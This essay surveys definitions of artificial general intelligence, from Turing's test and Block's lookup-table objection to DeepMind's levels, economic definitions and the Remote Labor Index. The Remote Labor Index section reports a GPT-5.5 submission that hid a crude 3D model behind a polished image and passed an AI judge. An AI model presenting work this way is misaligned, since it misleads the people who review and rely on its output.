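# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether recombining known solutions counts

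## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work on many kinds of problem, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on what "general" requires. They have proposed judging a system by the range of tasks it can do, how it compares with people, how well it learns, and whether it produces new ideas. These definitions differ most on whether a system counts as AGI if it finds and combines existing solutions or copies what people do. Critics say that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, do little else, so whether AGI already exists depends a good deal on the definition.

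In September 2026 two executives said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) prints the post in full. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30bn in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are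 coming* (2026). Huang had already said much the same in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither statement named "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold", and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and noted that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the abilities in question.

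The complaint holds up fairly well. Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have elsewhere defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional exams across many fields, but the post did not mention this. The Next Web attributes the definition in OpenAI's charter to Brockman and paraphrases it as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's wording is about outperforming people at economically valuable work, and Brockman's own remarks were much looser. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman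 answered that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman's colleagues gave different answers within about ten days. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports them together. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system worthy of the name by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the company had come 80% of the way. OpenAI's leaders were evidently not all using the same scale to measure progress towards AGI.

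### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated weapons production and the risks of technology, but few people noticed. A group of AI researchers later came up with the phrase independently. According to 虎嗅网, they were planning a book in 2001 and could not agree on a title. They rejected "Real AI", and nobody much liked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. The group adopted it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud, whom they did not know, joined one of the community's online discussions and said he had coined the phrase, which the others checked and confirmed. A series of workshops used the name from 2006.

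Legg and the other researchers wanted a name for an ambition that most of their field had given up. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of this community, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that people who talked of building "real thinking machines" were seen as cranks. The researchers were contrasting their ambition with systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Scientific American*'s *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, took it as a slight on everybody else's work. She points out that many of the supposedly narrow projects, such as teaching computers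 to play games, later helped the whole field advance.

That first contrast was about breadth and did not specify how good the system had to be at any one thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first LLMs could barely write a paragraph, but people could ask them about almost anything, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with them. Goertzel holds that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Many people now use "AGI" to mean an AI that is both general and better than people.

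Some of the pioneers now don't apply the word to LLMs, for reasons that have little to do with breadth. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system could fully meet Bach's objection by learning from less data and still never have an original idea, which is Goertzel's concern.

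### How a large language model is made

Both complaints bear on how developers build LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a very large body of mostly human-written text, assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) at each point. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Pretraining is a form of imitation because the target is always what somebody wrote. This imitation is demanding because predicting text well takes grammar and, as Musser notes,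 considerable knowledge of the world.

Developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. For example, the model might attempt the same programming exercise many times. A checker runs and scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. "Imitation" describes this stage badly, because nobody has to supply an example to copy and the highest-scoring solution may be one that no person would have written. It is harder to say whether this stage produces anything new, because training can only strengthen attempts that the model happens to make.

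The finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can still pick up a task from material in the prompt (in-context learning), and it can write notes to a file and read them later. But it has no built-in way to keep learning lasting knowledge and skills, as people do (continual learning). How much this matters is part of the dispute over definitions. The interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might mean an LLM that can learn continuously. Brockman replied that whether memories sit in the weights or on a "scratchpad" is a detail, so long as the system can learn from its user and adapt, and that written notes had gone further than almost anyone expected.

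### Retrieval, recombination and concept formation

People who say that LLMs only rearrange what people already know conflate several ways of solving a problem. One is retrieval, which means producing a stored solution to a problem already solved. For example, a surveyor who needs the area of a rectangular field, 100 metres by 60, can look up the answer, 6,000 square metres, in a handbook table.

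Suppose instead that the field also includes a triangle, with a base of 60 metres and a height of 40 metres, attached to one of the rectangle's short sides. The handbook has no rule for that combined shape, but it has rules for rectangles and triangles. The surveyor draws a line between the two parts, applies each rule, and adds the two areas, 6,000 and 1,200 square metres. This is an example of recombination, which means joining known ideas or methods to solve a problem that none of them solves alone.

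Now suppose one side of the field is a curving river bank. The field is a kilometre long, and its width *x* kilometres from the narrow end is *x*² kilometres. The surveyor can estimate its area with rectangular strips. Strips a tenth of a kilometre wide add up to 0.285 square kilometres if they all stay inside the bank, and 0.385 if they overlap it. With strips a hundredth of a kilometre wide, the figures are 0.328 and 0.338. Thinner strips always give a closer estimate, but no number of them gives the exact area. Finding it requires another idea, that the area is the single number both sums approach as the strips get thinner, which here is one third. Mathematicians call such a number a limit, and they went on to use the idea for speeds, volumes and the orbits of planets. Coming up with the limit is an example of concept formation, which means arriving at an idea that is not among those one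 was given and that later thinking can build on.

A sceptic can describe the mathematical concept of a limit as a combination of two older ideas, dividing an area into strips and getting closer to a value. Forming a new concept then starts to look like recombination done well. One of the main differences between definitions of AGI is whether they treat the two as different in kind.

In practice, it is also hard to tell which of these routes led to an answer. A student who answers "one third" today has very likely seen the method in a textbook, and so is applying a concept that was once new. To classify an answer, one has to know what the solver already knew, and for an LLM that means knowing what was in a body of text too large for anyone to read. Scientific American reports a related objection by Mitchell to giving LLMs the bar exam and other tests designed for people: a good score does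 not show whether a system is regurgitating its training data or can learn flexibly. Even specialists can mistake a retrieved solution for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems, but GPT-5 had found those solutions in the existing literature, according to 虎嗅网.

### Four imagined systems

Researchers still argue about the proportions in which real LLMs mix these abilities, so a definition is easier to test on four imagined systems.

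The lookup table stores an answer to every question anyone could ask it. Given a question, it finds the entry and prints it without working anything out, whether the question is about the river field or the rectangle. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of just twenty words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. But its answers would be as good as those of any other system, so it is a hard case for anyone who wants to define intelligence by answers.

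The combiner has every published method in every field and can go on combining them indefinitely. It would immediately solve the rectangle with the triangle, along with engineering and legal problems that need a dozen methods from as many specialities. It would often solve problems that no person had solved, but it would never add a new kind of idea. A combiner built before anyone had thought of limits would keep cutting the river field into thinner strips forever, getting better estimates without arriving at the idea of a limit.

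The imitator does what a typical person in the job would do. As a surveyor, it measures the field, applies the usual rules, rounds where surveyors round and makes the mistakes surveyors make. It handles the river bank however the profession currently does. An employer who saw only the work would have no reason to prefer the person, or to expect the imitator to do anything the person would not have done.

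The learner knows very little at first and would fail the surveyors' exam, and most other exams, on its first day. After seeing a few worked examples of measuring one type of field, it can measure other fields of that type. With a few examples from a quite different trade, it can do that work too.

The question to put to each definition of AGI is which of these four it counts.

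## Definitions by breadth of tasks and economic value

Many definitions of AGI depend only on the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It doesn't matter under these definitions whether the system remembered a method, pieced it together from known ones or invented it.

There is a good case for defining AGI by what a system can do. Researchers can check whether a program runs or a translation is accurate, even though they disagree about what thinking consists of and how to detect it in a machine. Examiners judge people by what they can do too. AI's effects on jobs and security also depend on what systems can do. An accountant who loses work to a machine is no better off if the machine was only recombining textbook methods. A definition that requires a particular inner process also risks denying that a system is intelligent no matter what it achieves.

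### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a framework. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" two decades earlier. They reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them.

The most relevant principle is that a definition should focus on capabilities rather than processes. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they consider the second question easier to answer and more useful for judging a system's impact. So an AGI need not be conscious, understand things as people do or resemble a brain. They allow that future definitions might include processes, since research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day make it possible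 to measure them.

The other principles settle what to measure:

- A definition should cover both generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does them).
- The tasks should be cognitive and "metacognitive", which includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to a system's generality, but an AGI need not do them.
- Potential is enough. A system that could do a job counts even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of that job.
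- Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even if other tasks are easier to grade.
- There should be a series of levels, as there is for self-driving cars, instead of a single finish line.

Morris and colleagues then set performance against generality in a grid.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
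| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
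| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A model that beats 95% of skilled adults on four tasks in ten, but only 30% of them on the other six, is therefore still Emerging. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading LLMs were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

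The "general" column of the grid requires a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include learning new skills, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for everything people might want from it. Testing this is compatible with the rule against judging processes, since a tester can teach the system an unfamiliar card game and see how well it plays without knowing what changed inside. Some other definitions test only how efficiently a system learns such skills, but here learning is one ability among many. Morris and colleagues call it a prerequisite for generality, yet they leave open whether a system must pass any particular metacognitive test to reach a given level. If it need not, a system could be very poor at learning and still qualify through its other abilities.

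They also left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They proposed no benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google researchers, still describes a lack of empirical grounding and begins by classifying the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

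Choosing the tasks is partly a matter of values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the Levels framework among "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start from seemingly neutral aims such as a common language for comparing systems. The word "purportedly" seems fair, because if the tests have to use tasks that people value, somebody must decide whether comforting a patient counts for as much as auditing a bank.

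The grid is also coarse, with only two columns for generality, so a system that played every board game would share a column with a spelling checker. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses six grades instead. A system at G.0 can do nothing. One at G.1 has mastered a single task, such as one game, and cannot transfer that ability even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several domains that draw on different abilities, G.4 most domains of human cognitive work, and G.5 all of them.

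Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo G.1 for generality, Waymo's self-driving car G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet G.3. The two chatbots share a grade even though Claude could operate a computer and carry out longer plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals separately, so the generality scale counts domains, and none of its grades requires a system to learn anything new.

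### Whether language models were already general in 2023

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued that AGI had already arrived, citing that year's LLMs, such as GPT-4. According to Morris and colleagues, they considered generality the key property of AGI and thought these models had enough of it. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text, and pick up a task from a few examples or none. By 2026 Agüera y Arcas was dating AGI to the first LLMs.

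This view stays close to the term's original contrast with machines like Deep Blue. It also fits how people talk about children. Few people would call a six-year-old's intelligence narrow, since the child can attempt almost any task, even though they would do almost any job too badly to keep it.

Morris and colleagues reply that generality counts only when a model also performs well. In their view, if a model often writes incorrect code, coding is not yet one of its abilities. They still call the 2023 models Emerging AGI, so their disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is mostly about whether those models should be called AGI without a qualifier. Neither side objects to recombination. A model that could only recombine what people had already written, but could do so on any subject, would be general enough for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

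### Economic definitions

Some definitions of AGI test for the abilities that employers pay for. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Under his proposal, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's lecture slides give sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so physical work counts. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, ranks the test as more demanding than one of Goertzel's tests, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

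OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is less demanding than Nilsson's definition in one way, because most work is enough, and more demanding in another, because the systems must outperform people, not just replace them. Morris and colleagues place this threshold at their Exceptional level. They like that the definition ignores mechanism and offers a yardstick, but point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a system generally has to be in use before it produces economic value.

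The charter's definition does not mention physical work. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. How hard the definition is to meet depends heavily on whether it covers physical work and whether "outperform" takes cost into account. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Physical work is therefore a much bigger obstacle to meeting a definition based on what employers would pay for than to meeting one based on what machines can do.

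The charter's standard also changes as AI improves. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation soon makes up little of the economy's value, and the work that machines still do badly makes up most of the rest. AI could keep taking over jobs without ever reaching "most", unless somebody fixes the list of jobs at a particular date.

For several years, OpenAI had a practical reason to define AGI more precisely, because under a term in its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors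 were entitled to, about $100bn.

Profit is a poor measure of generality because one popular narrow product could earn $100bn, while a general system could earn nothing if competitors gave away an equivalent. The $100bn threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, since it meant Microsoft would lose nothing until the investors' returns were achievable.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI.

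Six months later, fixed dates and a cap on payments replaced the AGI trigger. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers from the wording that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it has been removed.

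### Measuring paid work: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index directly measures how well AI agents do one kind of economically valuable work, freelance projects. These agents are LLMs set up to use software and work through many steps on their own. The index includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

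One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Another supplied a voiceover and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for the model of that name, which was released in November 2026. That was still the highest published score in early December. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra, the model with which Brockman had welcomed the "AGI era", at 20.8%.

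The human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match people's verdicts on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of projects from a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted only 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. It included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer would notice only by opening the file and inspecting it.

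On the charter's scale, 41.3% is below "most", and the figure covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely and hand over as files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

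Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a narrower definition, which AI comes closer to meeting. It requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which is close to the Competent level of the DeepMind grid. Mollick says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick also concedes that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

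The projects in the index require very little invention. Jewellers already know how to set a marquise stone, and animators already know how to fit pictures to a voice, so a system could in principle score 100% by applying and combining known techniques. The Center for AI Safety criticizes Fable 5's ring for the low-effort design of its prongs, which is a problem of craft rather than a lack of new ideas.

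### Whether many narrow skills make a general system

A system could consist of a thousand narrow programs, each built for one occupation, and a menu that sends every request to the right one. It might outperform people at most economically valuable work, but none of its programs would be any use for a new occupation.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that LLMs are closer to narrow intelligence than they look, and that making them bigger produces only "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk accepts that LLMs cover a huge range of tasks, including many that nobody explicitly trained them for, but objects that people still have to adapt them to each new job by writing the prompt, arranging extra training or choosing which documents the model should look up. Kriuk adds that an LLM cannot change its own structure to suit a problem, even when a decision tree (a simple branching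 set of rules) would solve it better.

The point about structure is weak because an LLM that writes and runs a decision tree is no more a decision tree than a person who draws one up. The point about human help is stronger, and researchers can test it by giving a system an unfamiliar job and recording how much help it needs.

Morris and colleagues can answer that the thousand programs are not general because they cannot learn a new skill. This answer works only if learning is mandatory, and their framework does not quite require it. The charter does not require learning either, so it would count the bundle for as long as the bundle did most economically valuable work. Jobs change, however, and somebody would have to keep writing new programs.

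No list of tasks is complete, so a system may pass every task on the list and still fail at one that was left out. Morris and colleagues accept this and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system keeps passing most of the new tasks, they can assume that any remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice.

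This reasoning is reliable only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of the rest. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test, as students do for the SAT. Success on a few tasks that the developers could not have anticipated is therefore better evidence of generality than success on another thousand of a familiar type.

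Adding tasks does less to answer the objection about invention. Most people earn their living by applying known solutions, so a system could do most paid work without ever having a new idea. Defenders of the economic test can reply that most people never add a concept to mathematics or law, yet nobody denies that they have general intelligence, so it would be odd to demand more of a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AGI must be a genius, but it is less convincing when the comparison is with humanity as a whole, which did come up with the mathematical concept of a limit. Even a whole workforce of machines could do most paid work without producing another idea of that kind.

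How much invention an economic test requires depends on how much of the economy it covers. Research mathematician is a job, so Nilsson's test, applied to every job, includes whatever invention mathematicians are paid for. A system could meet the charter's standard of "most" without that invention, because research is a small part of paid work. Weighting work by its eventual value to the world might make a few discoveries count for more than millions of routine surveys, but nobody could calculate those weights until long after the discoveries.

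### The verdict on the four systems

The lookup table does very well under a definition that ignores processes, because how it gets its answers doesn't matter. Even a test of learning may not exclude it. A test that gives some worked examples and then a new problem amounts to one long question, and the table has an entry for every question. It would fail as one of Nilsson's housekeeping cleaners because it has no hands. Defenders can reasonably say that a definition meant for real machines need not exclude one that nobody could build.

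The combiner is the more serious case because real systems might come to resemble it. It would be Exceptional or better at most cognitive tasks, since hardly anyone has mastered a dozen specialities, and it would easily meet the charter's definition if physical work does not count. It would fall short only on tasks that need a new kind of idea. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it would therefore reach G.4, which requires most domains of human cognitive work, but not G.5, which requires all of them.

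The imitator works like a typical person in the job, at about the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so it is a Competent AGI. It also passes Nilsson's test. It meets the charter's definition, which requires systems to outperform people, only if being faster or cheaper counts as outperforming. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have to count the imitator, the combiner and the table as AGI, because all three are broad enough.

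The learner fails every one of these tests on its first day. Morris and colleagues value its ability to learn, but it can do hardly anything else yet. Their principle that potential is enough applies only to systems that can already do a job but have not been put to work, so it does not cover the learner. Once the learner had picked up enough trades, it would qualify under all of these definitions, even though its ability to learn had not changed.

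## Definitions by human level: passing for a person and matching a person's abilities

Defining AGI by a list of tasks requires someone to choose the tasks, and the list always leaves something out. Other definitions compare machines with people. Some count a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation, while others require it to match the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people.

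### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" He argued that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, then the way to answer the question is to take an opinion poll, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game.

In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by saying that his longest strands of hair are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help her because the man can write the same thing. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

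Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after a five-minute conversation. People often treat these figures as his pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they come from a separate prediction.

The case for the game is that we can't look inside other people's minds either. We judge strangers' intelligence from what they say and do, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine that says the same things. The test is also flexible, since the interrogator can raise almost any subject and press on a weak answer. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the game as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that the practical contests came later.

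### Language models in the imitation game

Two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen, ran the most careful contest so far, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a replication with longer conversations. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at the same time, both trying to seem human, and then had to choose which was the person.

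The main study included 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received background such as recent news and a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, so 50% means they could not tell the two apart.

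| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
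| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people it was up against. Tripling the length of the conversation did not help interrogators much, although the longer conversations used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they report that judges identified the model correctly in 17 of 36 games, got it wrong in 16 and could not decide in three. That is about what guessing would produce, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. By contrast, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a human and a machine. Turing had the players type their answers so that tone of voice would not help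 the interrogator.

It is less clear that the game measures intelligence. Without the persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which picks out key words and turns them into questions. The persona made GPT-4.5 twice as successful without teaching it any mathematics or science. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system seems, which was harder to separate from intelligence in 1950. They add that a machine cannot win on style alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

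So a machine can fail a Turing test by showing too much knowledge, or pass by learning to make typos at the right moments. The result also depends on what interrogators expect of an AI. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

### Block's objection

The philosopher Ned Block anticipated part of this problem in 1981. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he points out that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one because people are easy to fool. He then removes the judge to make Turing's idea as strong as possible. Under his definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those nobody sends, so it cannot succeed just because the interrogator asked easy questions. Block later replaces "disposed to" with "able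 to" to allow for an intelligent system that is paralysed or unwilling to talk.

Block's objection is that even this definition lets in a machine with no intelligence at all:

1. A conversation of fixed length, say an hour, can contain only so many typed characters, so there are finitely many possible conversations.
2. In principle, a large team could go through them all and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible.
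3. The machine stores that collection. When the interrogator types a message, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that message, picks one and prints the next line.
4. After the interrogator's second message, it looks for stored conversations that match everything so far, and continues in the same way.
5. The machine therefore responds sensibly to anything, and the definition counts it as intelligent.
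6. But it only matches strings of characters and prints what the team chose. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the team.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This is the opposite of judging a system by its capabilities rather than its processes. Psychologism still allows a machine to be intelligent without working like a brain. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the stored conversations because they produce answers without any thinking about the question.

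### How big the table would be

The games Jones and Bergen ran let us estimate the size of such a table. The five-minute conversations had a median of eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. Suppose each of those four was eight words long, with thirty plausible choices for each word. There would be 30⁸, or about 7 × 10¹¹, possible opening messages. A sensible reply depends on what came before, so the table needs a separate entry for each sequence of messages. Four such messages can form about 2 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, roughly one for every 700 atoms in the Earth.

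The fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages. If eleven came from the interrogator, there are about 10¹³⁰ plausible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. That count is too low for Block's table, because his definition also covers gibberish. The game allowed 300 characters per message, and lower-case letters and spaces alone can fill one message in 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, ways.

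Several of Block's critics argue from the size of his imagined lookup table. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that an unrestricted conversation is a severe test because no feasible store of prepared answers could cover it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made the argument more precise in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). If a machine is small enough to fit in the universe and keeps giving sensible answers to unpredictable questions, it almost certainly has some general way of producing them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Critics can therefore object to the table's size without appealing to any mysterious inner quality.

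On this view, compactness is evidence of intelligence. It is certainly evidence against pure retrieval. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, fewer than the 700 billion opening messages in the estimate above, so it cannot store a separate reply to each opening, let alone to each conversation, and must handle many of them with shared methods.

But we can infer little about what those methods are from compactness. A table of the products of all pairs of hundred-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the multiplication method children learn at school fits on one page. A calculator that uses this method is very compact but forms no new concepts. A system that recombines known methods can also be compact, because a few thousand methods can be combined in an enormous number of ways. The size argument therefore excludes the lookup table but does not distinguish a system that recombines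 known methods from one that forms new concepts.

It also doesn't refute Block's main conclusion. Block claimed that giving sensible answers does not by definition make something intelligent, and a counterexample to a definition works even if the machine it describes could never be built. Anyone who rejects the table because of its size is already considering how it produces answers as well as the answers. The critics have a much stronger case on the practical question of what to conclude when a real machine talks sensibly for hours.

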